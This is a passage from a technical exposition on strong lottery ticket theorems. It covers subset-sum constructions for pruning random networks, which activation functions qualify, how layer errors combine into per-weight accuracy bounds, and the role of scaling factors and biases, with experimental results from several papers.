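Each copy is a separate source neuron with its own random incoming weights, so it needs its own subset sums. But all the copies can use the same blocks in the layer below, for the same reason that several outputs could share a block. The number of copies per target neuron therefore stays at about m throughout the network rather than multiplying from layer to layer. The network receives only one copy of each input, so the source's first layer has to make the others, using the two-layers-for-one construction. This is why the source needs L+1 layers.

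### Why the copies cost so little width

Making m copies of each hidden neuron increases the number of subset sum problems from about d²L to about md²L. By the union bound, each may then fail with probability at most δ/(md²L), which requires

m ≥ C log(md²L/δ),

and a similar condition for the error. Although m appears on both sides, it is inside a logarithm on the right, so a moderately larger m satisfies the condition. In the example with 100,000 target weights, 20 copies would increase the number of problems to 2 million and the logarithm from 16.1 to 19.1. Burkholz absorbs this increase into the constant, so the width is of the same order as in Pensia and colleagues' theorem.

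The source network of depth L+1 is shallower than the construction with alternating wide and narrow layers, but it doesn't necessarily have fewer random weights. Between two layers with m neurons for each target neuron, it has m² random weights per target weight, while the alternating construction has 2n. With m = 10 and n = 15, block sizes that Burkholz used in some experiments, that is 100 random weights compared with 30.

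### Which activation functions qualify

To copy the inputs, the first source layer has to reproduce x from an activation function φ. Burkholz shows that this doesn't require a ReLU. It is enough if φ(x) is close to px + c just above zero and to qx + c just below it, for slopes p and q with p + q ≠ 0. Then

x ≈ (φ(x) − φ(−x)) / (p + q).

The ReLU has slopes 1 and 0, so the formula becomes the earlier exact identity. The formula is also exact for the leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope α instead of zero. The tanh function has slope 1 on both sides and differs from x by at most |x|³/3 near zero, so the error at x = 0.1 is about 0.0003. The logistic sigmoid has slope 1/4 on both sides and c = 1/2. The absolute value |x| does not qualify, because its slopes of 1 and −1 cancel. The shifted ReLU max(0, x − 1) does not qualify either, because it is constant around zero.

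For tanh and the sigmoid, the approximation holds only for small inputs, so the first layer's weights must start small and the second layer's weights must be correspondingly large. The sigmoid also adds an unwanted 1/2 at every neuron. Burkholz removes it by initialising the weights in pairs of opposite sign, so the constants cancel.

These conditions apply only to the first source layer. In later layers, the random weights alone provide the numbers for the subset sums, and the activation affects only how errors spread. Those layers can therefore use any activation with a finite Lipschitz constant, provided the target and source use the same one.

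Burkholz's theorem also covers biases. If the mask deletes all the incoming weights of a first-layer neuron, the neuron outputs a constant that depends only on its random bias. The mask can build the target's biases from the constant outputs of a block of such neurons.

### Tickets built by following the proofs

These proofs specify a mask, so researchers can carry out the constructions on real networks. Because this requires a trained target network, the experiments test the constructions rather than a practical way of obtaining a network.

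In the digit-recognition experiment by Pensia and colleagues, the subset sums used 3,725,871 random numbers for the target's 397,000 weights, or about nine per weight. Each weight had its own numbers, so the experiment did not test whether outputs can share a block.

Pensia and colleagues also built the block structure into several networks, with five pairs of random weights for each target weight, and used edge-popup to search for a mask. When few parameters remained, networks with ReLUs in the added layer performed worse than those with a linear one. Pensia and colleagues suggest that the ReLU makes an already sparse network even sparser. This agrees with Burkholz's observation that a linear first layer would need the least width, because a linear neuron works for inputs of both signs.

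Burkholz tested both of her constructions on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Her target network had layers of 784, 300, 100 and 10 neurons, and repeated training and pruning had already reduced it to 18,600 parameters. For each parameter, she looked for the smallest subset of 20 random numbers, using at most 10 of them, whose sum was within 0.01 of the parameter's value.

With ReLUs, the target network reached 97.99% accuracy. The ticket pruned from the source network of depth 2L reached 97.96% with 119,200 parameters, and the ticket from the source of depth L+1 reached 97.78% with 1,106,500. Tanh doesn't need separate paths for positive and negative values, and its tickets were smaller, with 67,000 and 660,300 parameters respectively. Both were within 0.15 percentage points of the tanh target's 98.2% accuracy.

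All these tickets are much larger than their targets. In the ReLU case, the ticket of depth 2L has about 6 parameters for each one in the target, because each target weight becomes a sum of several random ones. The ticket of depth L+1 has about 59, because it builds such sums for every copy of a neuron. It doesn't compress the original network, since it has about four times as many parameters as that network had before any pruning. Burkholz argues that it is still preferable for fast computation because it has fewer neurons and layers than the deeper ticket, which may be true on some hardware.

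The difference between the constructions almost disappeared in a larger test. Burkholz trained a ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection and replaced only its final fully connected layers, which had 206,000 parameters, with tickets. With ReLUs, the ticket of depth L+1 had 1.91 million parameters and the ticket of depth 2L had 2.18 million. Both came within 0.02 percentage points of the target's 73.08% accuracy. The L+1 construction needed 10 random numbers per sum, while the 2L construction, which sums products, needed 15. Burkholz estimated the errors from a sample of 100,000 instead of solving every subset sum.

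In these tests both constructions imitated the same target. In practice the source's depth is more likely to be fixed, and then the L+1 construction can use a deeper target. Burkholz compared the two on a small classification task called Circle, using a source of depth 26:

| | Depth 2L construction | Depth L+1 construction |
|---|---|---|
| Target depth | 13 | 25 |
| Target parameters | 2,133 | 190 |
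| Target accuracy | 99.86% | 99.76% |
| Ticket parameters | 98,393 | 18,891 |
| Largest ticket width | 15,375 | 170 |
| Ticket accuracy | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The L+1 construction still used more parameters for each target parameter, about 99 compared with 46. It produced the smaller ticket because the deeper target had only an eleventh as many parameters. The widths are exactly the number of blocks multiplied by the block size. The shallower target's widest layer has 1,024 neurons, so with one more block for the biases, 1,025 blocks of 15 give a width of 15,375. The deeper target's widest layer has 16 neurons, so 17 blocks of 10 give a width of 170.

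The result depends on the two targets Burkholz chose. She points out that a much sparser target of depth 13 might exist, for which the construction of depth 2L could again give the smaller ticket.

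## How the errors of the layers combine

The constructions in the last two sections give every weight of the ticket nearly the right value. But the theorems bound the error in the final output, and an error from the first layer passes through all the later layers before reaching the output. How accurate each weight must be therefore depends on how much the layers after it can enlarge an error.

### The inequality for one layer

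Let Wᵢ be the target's matrix in layer i, and let Ŵᵢ be the matrix that replaces it in the ticket. Each entry of Ŵᵢ is a sum built from the random weights that the mask keeps. For a given input x, let Fᵢ be the target's output after layer i and Gᵢ the ticket's, with F₀ = G₀ = x. The error after layer i is eᵢ = ‖Fᵢ − Gᵢ‖.

An activation function with Lipschitz constant λ enlarges differences by at most a factor of λ, so

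eᵢ ≤ λ‖WᵢFᵢ₋₁ − ŴᵢGᵢ₋₁‖.

The two products differ in the matrix and also in the vector. Adding and subtracting ŴᵢFᵢ₋₁ separates these differences:

WᵢFᵢ₋₁ − ŴᵢGᵢ₋₁ = Ŵᵢ(Fᵢ₋₁ − Gᵢ₋₁) + (Wᵢ − Ŵᵢ)Fᵢ₋₁.

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, which gives

eᵢ ≤ λ‖Ŵᵢ‖eᵢ₋₁ + λ‖Wᵢ − Ŵᵢ‖·‖Fᵢ₋₁‖.

The part with eᵢ₋₁ is the error from earlier layers, scaled by the pruned layer. The rest is the new error that layer i adds, which grows with the size of the layer's input. For example, a weight that is off by 0.01 causes an error of 0.01 when its input is 1 and 0.1 when its input is 10.

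In the two-layers-for-one construction, the sums for positive and negative inputs can differ slightly, so Ŵᵢ is not strictly a single matrix. This does not invalidate the error bound for ReLU networks, because only the first layer receives negative inputs, and its inputs carry no error from earlier layers.

Applying the inequality layer after layer leaves one term per layer. For three layers with ReLUs,

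e₃ ≤ ‖Ŵ₃‖‖Ŵ₂‖·‖W₁ − Ŵ₁‖‖F₀‖ + ‖Ŵ₃‖·‖W₂ − Ŵ₂‖‖F₁‖ + ‖W₃ − Ŵ₃‖‖F₂‖.

The term for layer i in the bound is the new error from that layer times the product of the norms of all later layers. If ten layers each have norm 2, the bound multiplies an error from the first layer by 2⁹ = 512 and leaves an error from the last layer unchanged.

### An example with two weights

Suppose the target is σ(0.8σ(0.5x)) and the ticket is σ(0.81σ(0.49x)), so both weights are off by 0.01. At x = 1 the target outputs 0.4 and the ticket 0.3969, a difference of 0.0031.

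The inequality gives e₁ ≤ 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 after the first layer and

e₂ ≤ 0.81 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0131

after the second, more than four times the true error. The reason is that the two errors partly cancel. The first weight is too small, which lowers the output by 0.0081, and the second is too large, which raises it by 0.005. If the second weight were 0.79 instead of 0.81, both errors would lower the output. The bound and the true error would then both be 0.0129. Without information about signs, nobody can improve on the inequality here.

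One can also add and subtract WᵢGᵢ₋₁, which gives

eᵢ ≤ λ‖Wᵢ‖eᵢ₋₁ + λ‖Wᵢ − Ŵᵢ‖·‖Gᵢ₋₁‖.

This version uses the norm of the target's layer and the size of the ticket's signal. In the example it gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.49 = 0.0129. In both versions, one factor belongs to the pruned network, and assumptions about the target do not directly limit it. The published proofs differ mainly in how they bound this factor.

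### When no layer enlarges errors

Malach and colleagues bound the error using the norms of the target network's weight matrices. They assume these norms are at most 1, so no layer increases the error it receives from the previous one. If each layer adds at most ε/L of new error, the total is at most iε/L after i layers and at most ε after all L layers.

This induction works only if every pruned layer is accurate on the signal it receives in the ticket. That signal already contains errors, so its size can slightly exceed 1, but the guarantee for a layer covers only inputs of size up to 1. Malach and colleagues therefore require an accuracy of ε/(2L) on inputs of size up to 1. Without biases, doubling a layer's input doubles its error, so the error is at most ε/L on inputs of size up to 2. However, halving the allowed error quadruples the width of their source network, since the width grows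 as 1/ε².

Pensia and colleagues also start from ε/(2L), but they keep track of the signal's growth. Each pruned layer makes an error of at most ε/(2L) times the length of its input. The ticket's signal can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1 + ε/(2L) per layer, and the errors add up to

Σᵢ (1 + ε/(2L))^(i−1) · ε/(2L) = (1 + ε/(2L))^L − 1 < e^(ε/2) − 1 < ε,

where i runs from 1 to L and ε is below 1. (Here e is the number 2.718….) For L = 10 and ε = 0.01, each layer may add a relative error of 0.0005, and the total is 0.00501. The growth of the signal adds almost nothing to the 0.005 that ten equal errors would give, so the proof uses only half of its allowance. A relative error of 0.000995 per layer would have been enough. Since the width depends on the logarithm of the accuracy, this waste costs very little. Kumar and colleagues use the same allowance of ε/(2L) per layer for weights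 of limited precision.

Pensia and colleagues extend their result to other activations, but their bound on the signal uses ‖σ(y)‖ ≤ ‖y‖, which fails for the logistic sigmoid because σ(0) = 1/2. One could instead bound the norm of the output of a layer of d sigmoids by √d, which adds a factor of √d inside the logarithm.

Limiting the norms to 1 also makes the theorem weaker than it looks. Orseau and colleagues point out that this limit generally makes the signal shrink quickly with depth. If ten layers each have norm 0.6, an input of length 1 produces an output of length at most 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, so a ticket with every weight deleted would be within ε = 0.01 of the target. Even layers of norm exactly 1 can lose most of the signal, because a ReLU sets negative entries to zero. If each of nine ReLUs removes half of the squared length, an input of length 1 produces an output of length 0.044, and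 an error of 0.01 is 23% of that. For such targets, the guarantee is useful only if ε is much smaller than the output.

### Larger norms and the accuracy of each weight

Orseau and colleagues dropped the limit on the norms. They use the pruned network's norms and the target's signal, and they translate the result into an allowed error for each weight:

ε_w = ε / ( e · L · λ · d^(3/2) · F_max · ∏ max{1, λᵢ‖Ŵᵢ‖} ).

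Here d is the largest width, λ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any activation, and F_max is the largest absolute value that any input or neuron before the output takes. If every weight of the ticket is within ε_w of the corresponding target weight, the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε.

The factors come from the unrolled sum. An error matrix with entries of at most ε_w has a norm of at most dε_w, and a signal with d entries has a length of at most √d·F_max. Multiplying these two bounds gives the factor d^(3/2). The factor L is the number of layers, and the product bounds how much later layers can stretch the errors. A layer with a norm below 1 counts as 1 in the product, because it can't shrink errors that arise after it.

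Orseau and colleagues get the number e from a general lemma about sequences, but it is unnecessary. Each term of the unrolled sum is at most the largest new error times the product, so adding the L terms gives the same formula without e.

The formula also contains the norms of the pruned matrices, which depend on how accurate the pruning was. This circularity is harmless in practice because, if every entry of Ŵᵢ is within ε_w of the corresponding entry of Wᵢ, then ‖Ŵᵢ‖ is at most ‖Wᵢ‖ + dε_w, where dε_w is tiny.

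Consider again a target of width 100 and depth 10, with ε = 0.01, ReLUs and F_max = 1. When the norms are at most 1, the allowed error per weight is

0.01 / (2.718 × 10 × 1000) ≈ 3.7·10⁻⁷.

Without a limit on the norms, a 100×100 matrix with entries between −1 and 1 can have a norm of up to 100. Ten such matrices contribute a factor of 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰, and the allowed error falls to about 3.7·10⁻²⁷.

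Each additional decimal place of accuracy requires only about 91 more neurons per target weight in Orseau and colleagues' construction. Twenty more decimal places add about 1,820, which raises their bound from 630 to 2,450. In the version that reuses neurons, the bound rises from 144 to 574. The required accuracy is exponential in the depth L, so taking its logarithm gives a term proportional to L log d.

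With the same change, Malach and colleagues' method would need 10⁴⁰ times as many neurons per weight, because its number of neurons grows as 1/ε_w² and the accuracy would have to be 10²⁰ times finer. Their limit on the norms keeps the source network polynomial in size. With subset sums, the limit is mostly a convenience, and Pensia and colleagues remark that their theorem extends readily to other norm bounds.

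### A separate allowance for each layer

Orseau and colleagues apply one allowed error to the entire network, so it has to suit the most sensitive layer. Burkholz gives each layer l its own allowance,

ε_l = ε / ( L · n_l · T^(L−l+1) · (1 + M_(l−1)) · (1 + ε/L) · ∏ (‖W_k‖ + ε/L) ),

where k runs from l + 1 to L − 1. In this formula n_l is the width of the layer, T is the Lipschitz constant of the activation, and M_(l−1) is the largest value that the sum of the absolute entries of the layer's incoming signal can take. Burkholz chose ε_l so that each layer contributes at most ε/L to the final error. The small terms ε/L cover the differences between the pruned matrices and the target's. Everything on the right-hand side therefore belongs to the target, and one can calculate the allowances before pruning anything.

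Burkholz measures signals by the sum of their absolute entries, so ‖W_k‖ must be the matching norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any column, although her notation usually denotes row sums. The product omits the last layer because she bounds each output separately and limits the weights to at most 1 in absolute value.

Separate allowances help when later layers have large norms but the signal stays about the same size. In a ten-layer network with norms of 2, the first layer then needs weights roughly 2⁸ = 256 times as accurate as the last, because the product for the first layer covers layers 2 to 9. If the signal itself doubles at every layer, the difference disappears. An early layer has a small incoming signal and many later layers, while a late layer has a large signal and few. Bounding every signal by the norms before it gives, apart from negligible terms,

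e_L ≤ ‖x‖ · ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖ · Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ − Ŵᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖

for ReLUs. The relative errors of the layers simply add up, and it doesn't matter where in the network they occur.

For suitable targets, Burkholz's allowance is a constant times ε/(n_l L). Her earlier estimate, for convolutional and residual networks, divided ε by the total number of nonzero parameters and then by the number in each layer from l onwards. For the first layer of the 100-wide, ten-layer example, it divides ε by about 10⁴⁵ instead of 1,000. Otsuka and colleagues apply the same add-and-subtract step to attention networks one block at a time, with smaller allowances for earlier blocks.

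### What biases change

With biases, a layer computes σ(Wᵢx + bᵢ). It still stretches an incoming error by the same factor, because the bias does not depend on the input. The error that the layer itself introduces gains a term λ‖bᵢ − b̂ᵢ‖. A bias acts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so it can be treated as another connection.

Fischer, Gadhikar and Burkholz (2021), in *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases*, extend the error bound of Orseau and colleagues to networks with biases. Their formula replaces the size of the signal with 1 plus that size, and it counts one more connection for each neuron that has a bias. They note that large weights in every layer can still make the allowed error exponentially small in the depth L. If the weight norms are at most 1, the allowed error shrinks only in proportion to 1/L, with a constant that depends on the number of connections and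 the size of the signals.

Biases have a larger indirect effect, because they can lengthen the signal. Suppose all ten layers have norm 1 and bias vectors of length 1, and the error in each matrix and each bias vector is at most η. Without biases, the signal never exceeds length 1, and the final error is at most about 10η. With biases, the signal entering layer i can have length i, so the layer can add an error of (i + 1)η. The total over ten layers is then about 65η, and it grows as the square of the depth.

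The shortcuts that Malach and colleagues and Pensia and colleagues use also fail without changes when layers have biases. Both rely on a layer's error scaling by the same factor as its input, which isn't true once a bias is added to the sum. A proof with biases has to bound the signals directly, as Fischer and colleagues do.

### The allowances side by side

All these versions start from the same inequality but allow very different errors. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026), a statistics paper unrelated to pruning, gives a more recent version for two ReLU networks whose weights and biases all lie between −1 and 1. If no parameter differs by more than Δ between the networks, their outputs on inputs between 0 and 1 differ by at most Δ times the number of weight matrices times the product of (width + 1) over the input and all hidden layers.

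For the network of width 100 and depth 10 with ε = 0.01, the proofs allow each weight the following error:

| Version | Conditions on the target | Allowed error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | Operator norms at most 1 | 5·10⁻⁷ |
| Pensia and colleagues | Operator norms at most 1 | 5·10⁻⁸ |
| Orseau and colleagues | Operator norms and neuron outputs at most 1 | 3.7·10⁻⁷ |
| Orseau and colleagues | Weights and neuron outputs at most 1 | 3.7·10⁻²⁷ |
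| Burkholz | Column sums at most 1; neuron outputs in each layer sum to at most 1 | 5·10⁻⁶ |
| Burkholz | Column sums at most 1; each neuron output at most 1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* | Weights and biases at most 1 | 9·10⁻²⁴ |

Some of the differences come only from how the error is calculated. Pensia and colleagues add up the errors of all 10,000 weights in a layer as if each weight acted on an input of 1, although the whole signal vector has a length of about 1. Using the norm of the error matrix instead would allow an error of about 10⁻⁵ per weight. The two rows for Burkholz use the same formula and differ only in the largest signal allowed.

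In the two worst-case rows, the bound from the statistics paper allows a larger error than the formula of Orseau and colleagues with F_max = 1, even though it has no condition on the neurons' outputs. If F_max took its worst-case value of 100⁹ = 10¹⁸, their formula would allow an error of only about 4·10⁻⁴⁵. Their formula combines the largest signal anywhere in the network with the norms of all the layers, although a signal that large can arise only near the end, where few layers remain to enlarge the error. This counts the growth twice, which the statistics bound avoids.

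### How loose the bounds are

A bound of this kind can be far larger than the actual error, as the digit-recognition experiment of Pensia and colleagues shows. The error in each weight was at most 0.01. The first matrix of their network is 500×784, and an error of 0.01 in every entry could give the error matrix a norm of 0.01 × √(500 × 784) ≈ 6.3. The first layer's error could then be six times as long as the input, yet the network's accuracy did not change. Accuracy does not measure output error, but errors that large would very probably have lowered it.

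Such a norm requires all the errors to have the same size and their signs to follow a coordinated pattern. If the errors were independent and uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, the norm would be about 0.29 by random matrix theory. Most of the errors in the experiment were well below 0.01, so the actual norm was probably even smaller.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives only an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, but together they leave positive inputs unchanged. Five such pairs have a product of norms of 1,024 and an actual Lipschitz constant of 1. The product is exact only if an error leaves each layer in the direction that the next one stretches most, and no ReLU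 removes part of it.

The worst-case norm of 100 is also rare. A 100×100 matrix reaches it only if every weight is 1 or −1 and each row equals the first row or its negative. If the weights are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the norm is about 11.5. With that norm, and F_max still equal to 1, the formula of Orseau and colleagues gives about 1,600 neurons per weight instead of 2,450.

A typical-case analysis could use all this, but it would need assumptions that the existence theorems avoid, such as that errors have random signs. If ten layers contribute independent errors of equal size that average to zero, the total is typically about √10 ≈ 3.2 times one of them instead of 10 times. Whether it is reasonable to assume random signs depends on the construction. The shrinking pieces of Orseau and colleagues always add up to slightly less than the weight they approximate, so their errors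 all pull weights towards zero. In a layer of positive weights, these errors add up. Ordinary subset sums can be too high or too low, and a mask could even be chosen so that a later layer compensates for an earlier one, as 0.81 does for 0.49 in the small example. But errors that cancel at one input may not cancel at another, and the theorems require one mask to work for all inputs.

Another approach is to estimate how much several layers together stretch an error. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) does this for networks with random weights. One step of the proof also splits a difference into one term per layer, but it bounds the later layers as a single block instead of multiplying their separate norms. Lottery ticket proofs can't use this result directly, because the layers that enlarge the error are not random. They are pruned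 from a random source network to behave like the layers of a trained target. One would have to measure or bound how much the target's later layers together stretch errors.

Tightening the bound would only modestly improve existence proofs based on subset sums. The number of neurons they need per weight grows with the logarithm of the bound, so removing the entire factor of 10²⁰ from the example would reduce that number only to about a quarter of its original value. The looseness matters far more to anyone who has already pruned a trained network and wants to know its error, because they use the bound directly and its full looseness carries over into their result.

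## What scaling factors do

The error bounds hold however the ticket's weights arose, but the existence theorems depend on the distribution of the random weights. Most of these theorems assume weights drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], while real networks start with much smaller weights. ReLU networks commonly use He initialisation, also called Kaiming initialisation, which gives the weights of a layer with n inputs a variance of 2/n. A uniform distribution on [−s, s] has variance s²/3, so the uniform version uses the half-width s = √(6/n). With 100 inputs, s is 0.245, and with 10,000 it is 0.0245.

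The constructions do not work unchanged with such small weights. A path through two weights of at most 0.245 multiplies its input by at most 0.06, so no single path can reproduce a target weight of 0.4. Malach and colleagues note that the usual range keeps gradient size independent of network size, which doesn't matter if one only prunes. They add that their theorem extends to any uniform range around zero if one scales the output correctly.

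### One factor for each layer

A weight drawn uniformly from [−s, s] and then divided by s is uniform on [−1, 1]. Multiplying the weights of each layer l by λ_l = 1/s_l therefore makes the source network meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. This factor is 4.08 in a layer with 100 inputs. (Here λ is a scaling factor, not the Lipschitz constant of the previous section.) The mask that the theorem provides also works for the original weights once they are multiplied by the same factors.

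Strictly speaking, a strong lottery ticket keeps its random weights as they are, and the scaling factor changes them. But the factor preserves their signs and the ratios between them. It also depends only on the initial range, so it carries no information about the target.

### Gathering the factors at the output

ReLU networks without biases need only one factor for the whole network. The ReLU is positively homogeneous, which means that σ(λt) = λσ(t) for every λ > 0. A positive factor can therefore move from one side of the activation to the other, and with three layers

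λ₃W₃ σ(λ₂W₂ σ(λ₁W₁x)) = λ₁λ₂λ₃ · W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x)).

Multiplying the output once by the product of the factors has the same effect as rescaling every layer. For ten layers with 100 inputs each, the product is 4.08¹⁰, or about 1.3 million.

The factor is this large because the range of the initial weights suits a dense network. Each neuron in a dense layer sums 100 small terms, which together keep the signal at about its original size. A ticket keeps only some of those terms, so its signal shrinks at every layer.

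On a computer, it can matter where the scaling factor is applied. If the final output should be 1, the ten-layer ticket produces about 8·10⁻⁷ before scaling. In 16-bit half precision, numbers of that size are 6·10⁻⁸ apart, so the scaled output can change only in steps of about 0.08. Fischer and colleagues warn that the shrinking output of deep networks could make it numerically infeasible to prune them in one step. A separate factor in each layer avoids the problem because it keeps the signal from becoming so small.

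### The factor multiplies the error too

Let ĝ be the ticket's output before the multiplication. Since

‖f(x) − λĝ(x)‖ = λ‖f(x)/λ − ĝ(x)‖,

a final error of at most ε requires an error of at most ε/λ before the multiplication. With ε = 0.01 and a factor of 1.3 million, that is about 8·10⁻⁹. If the ticket were accurate only to 0.01 before the multiplication, the guarantee afterwards would be about 13,000. Even a ticket with every weight deleted would meet that looser requirement, because a target output of 1 becomes less than 10⁻⁶ when divided by λ.

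The smaller tolerance doesn't require more random weights, because the weights have shrunk in the same proportion. In the earlier subset sum example, 0.66 − 0.52 + 0.23 = 0.37 missed the target 0.36 by 0.01. Multiplying every number by 0.245 gives a sum of 0.0907 and a target of 0.0882, which differ by 0.00245. The factor of 4.08 then restores the original error of 0.01. The same subset is best at both scales, so the blocks of neurons can stay the same size.

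Orseau and colleagues use this rescaling in the other direction to handle target weights larger than 1. They divide each weight and the tolerance by the largest weight, w_max, apply their result for weights up to 1, and multiply back by w_max. The number of size intervals that the random weights must fill grows only with the logarithm of w_max. Raising w_max from 1 to 10 adds fewer than six intervals in base 3/2.

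### Decisions and numerical predictions

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, and multiplying every score by the same positive factor doesn't change which is highest. For example, if the scores are 2.1, 1.3 and −0.4, the first is still the highest after all three are divided by 1.3 million. One can therefore omit the output factor when only the choice of class matters.

The classifier's probabilities do depend on the factor. Most classifiers compute them with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. With ten scores all close to 10⁻⁶, every class gets a probability of almost exactly 10%. The decision doesn't change, but the loss is almost the same as for random guessing.

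In regression, where the output is itself the prediction, the factor is essential. Fischer and colleagues propose estimating it from data, partly because the size of the target's weights is usually unknown. If the ticket produces outputs zᵢ and the correct answers are yᵢ, the factor that minimises the squared error is

λ = Σ yᵢzᵢ / Σ zᵢ².

For outputs of 0.1 and 0.2 and correct answers of 1 and 3, this gives 0.7/0.05 = 14, so the predictions become 1.4 and 2.8. For other losses, one can search numerically for the best scaling factor. Malach and colleagues' theorem on deleting whole neurons also allows the output to be multiplied by a constant.

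### Biases must follow the layers before them

With biases, scaling every parameter by the same factor no longer multiplies the output by a constant. For example, the network σ(0.8σ(0.5x + 0.1) + 0.2) outputs 0.68 at x = 1, and halving all four parameters reduces this to 0.22. Multiplying by 2² = 4, which would restore the output of a two-layer network without biases, gives 0.88 instead of 0.68.

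The second bias causes the discrepancy. It is added to a signal that two halved layers have reduced to a quarter of its original size, so the bias should also be a quarter of its original value. Changing the bias from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the output 0.17, and four times that is 0.68.

Fischer and colleagues prove the general rule that multiplying the weights of each layer l by λ_l and its biases by λ₁λ₂⋯λ_l multiplies the output by the product of all the factors. Spreading a single factor λ evenly over L layers means multiplying each weight by λ^(1/L) and each bias in layer l by λ^(l/L).

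The initial biases follow the same rule. Those in layer l are drawn from a range with half-width s₁s₂⋯s_l, which in the ten-layer example is 0.245 in the first layer and about 8·10⁻⁷ in the tenth. The source can still carry a signal, because under He initialisation the average squared length of its output is about ‖x‖² + 1. Almost all of the added 1 comes from the first layer's biases. With n neurons per layer, the second layer's biases add about 2/n.

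An output scaling factor cannot replace nonzero biases. A ReLU network without biases outputs 0 at x = 0, whatever its size, so it misses the constant function 0.5 by 0.5 there. Fischer and colleagues conclude that such networks cannot approximate every continuous function. The broad version of the strong claim therefore needs nonzero biases or an extra input that always equals 1.

With biases scaled this way, Fischer and colleagues prove an existence theorem for sources of depth 2L. The required width is of the same order as without biases, and the output factor is the product of 1/s over all 2L source layers. This product can be very large because wide source layers feed thousands of inputs into the next layer. For a pruned digit-recognition network, they built a source with layers of 784, 31,400, 300, 12,040, 100, 4,040 and 10 neurons. With He's uniform range, its output factor would be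 about 28 million.

Fischer and colleagues tested the construction with uniform, normal and orthogonal weights. The target network had 18,697 parameters and 97.96% accuracy. The tickets had 106,000 to 121,000 parameters and reached 97.94% to 97.98% accuracy.

### Activations that are linear only near zero

A scaling factor cannot be moved from inside an activation such as tanh to outside it, since tanh(2) is 0.96 but 2·tanh(1) is 1.52. A separate factor for each layer still works because it multiplies the weights before the activation acts, but a single factor at the output does not work. A factor cannot be moved through the softmax in attention layers either, so the initial scale matters there as well.

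Tanh also copies inputs accurately only if they are small, which is why Burkholz starts the source with small weights followed by large ones. She draws the incoming weights from [−s, s] and the outgoing weights from

[−1/(|p + q|s), 1/(|p + q|s)],

where p and q are the slopes of the activation just above and just below zero. For tanh both slopes are 1, so the outgoing weights can be as large as 1/(2s). When an outgoing weight multiplies an incoming one, s cancels. The subset sum problem is therefore the same for every s, and the required width does not change.

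A smaller s reduces the error from tanh's curvature. For an input between −1 and 1, the number entering the tanh is at most s in size, and tanh changes it by at most s³/3. The outgoing weight multiplies this error by at most 1/(2s), so the error per path is at most s²/6. This bound is about 0.0017 for s = 0.1 and 0.000017 for s = 0.01. As s decreases, the curvature error shrinks faster than the outgoing weights grow, so a small enough s can always meet the tolerance.

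The weights can become extreme, however. If the total error from 15 paths must be at most 10⁻⁷, this bound requires s to be about 0.0002, and the outgoing weights can then be as large as 2,500. The right scaling factors also depend on the required accuracy, whereas for ReLUs they depend only on the initial range.

With the sigmoid, the large outgoing weights also multiply the constant 1/2 in each neuron's output. At s = 0.01, these weights can reach 200, so a single path can add an unwanted 100. Burkholz considered absorbing these constants into the bias but found that the necessary width could grow in proportion to their sum. She avoids this growth by pairing weights of opposite sign. On MNIST, her sigmoid target network reached 98.08% accuracy, and the tickets from her two constructions reached 98.08% and 98.07%.

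### Adding more small weights instead

One can also leave the small weights as they are and use more of them. Reaching 0.9 takes at least four numbers no larger than 0.245. Orseau and colleagues estimate that with weights of size about 1/√n, on the order of √n times as many samples would be enough to rebuild the large target weights.

That estimate applies to sums of single weights, but in the construction that uses two layers to approximate one, each piece is a product of two weights. If both weights are at most 0.245, their product is at most 0.06, and a target weight of 1 needs at least 17 pieces. If both ranges shrink as 1/√n, the largest possible product shrinks as 1/n, so the number of pieces must grow at least in proportion to n.

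Under He initialisation, even more neurons are needed, because adding hidden neurons also shrinks their outgoing weights. With 100 inputs and a block of m neurons for each, the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights is at most 6/(100√m). Even if all m products in a block had the right sign and the largest possible size, they could add up to 1 only if m were at least 278. A scaling factor requires no extra neurons, so it keeps the network much smaller unless the target's weights are also small.

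Orseau and colleagues suggest another approach for when w_max, the size of the largest target weight, is unknown. Half of the samples use a range suited to weights up to 1, a quarter use one for weights up to 2, an eighth use one for weights up to 4, and so on. This takes at most 4w_max times as many samples as would be needed if w_max were known.

### Experiments in which scale mattered

Scale also affected early searches for strong tickets, which had no target network to copy. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues froze a network's random weights and trained only the mask. At every training step, they multiplied each layer's weights by the total number of weights in the layer divided by the number kept, so the factor was 2 if the mask kept half. The table gives the test accuracies in percent. Conv2, Conv4 and Conv6 are image networks with two, four and six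 convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected ones.

| Network and data | Mask without rescaling | Mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| Conv2, CIFAR-10 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Conv4, CIFAR-10 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| Conv6, CIFAR-10 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain from scaling rose with depth, from 0.6 to 11 percentage points, as one would expect if the signal shrinks at every layer. If half the weights were kept in every layer, the scaling factors in Conv6 would multiply to 2⁹ = 512.

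But these scaling factors do not change a classifier's decisions when the biases are zero, as they usually are at initialisation, so rescaling cannot have changed the accuracy of any given mask. It must have helped the search find better masks, probably because the size of the outputs affects the loss and its gradients.

Ramanujan and colleagues multiplied the standard deviation of the initial weights by √(1/k), where k is the fraction of weights the mask keeps. This factor is 1.83 when k is 30%. It restores the variance of a neuron's input when the terms in its sum have random signs. The larger factor of 1/k used by Zhou and colleagues would be right if all the terms had the same sign.

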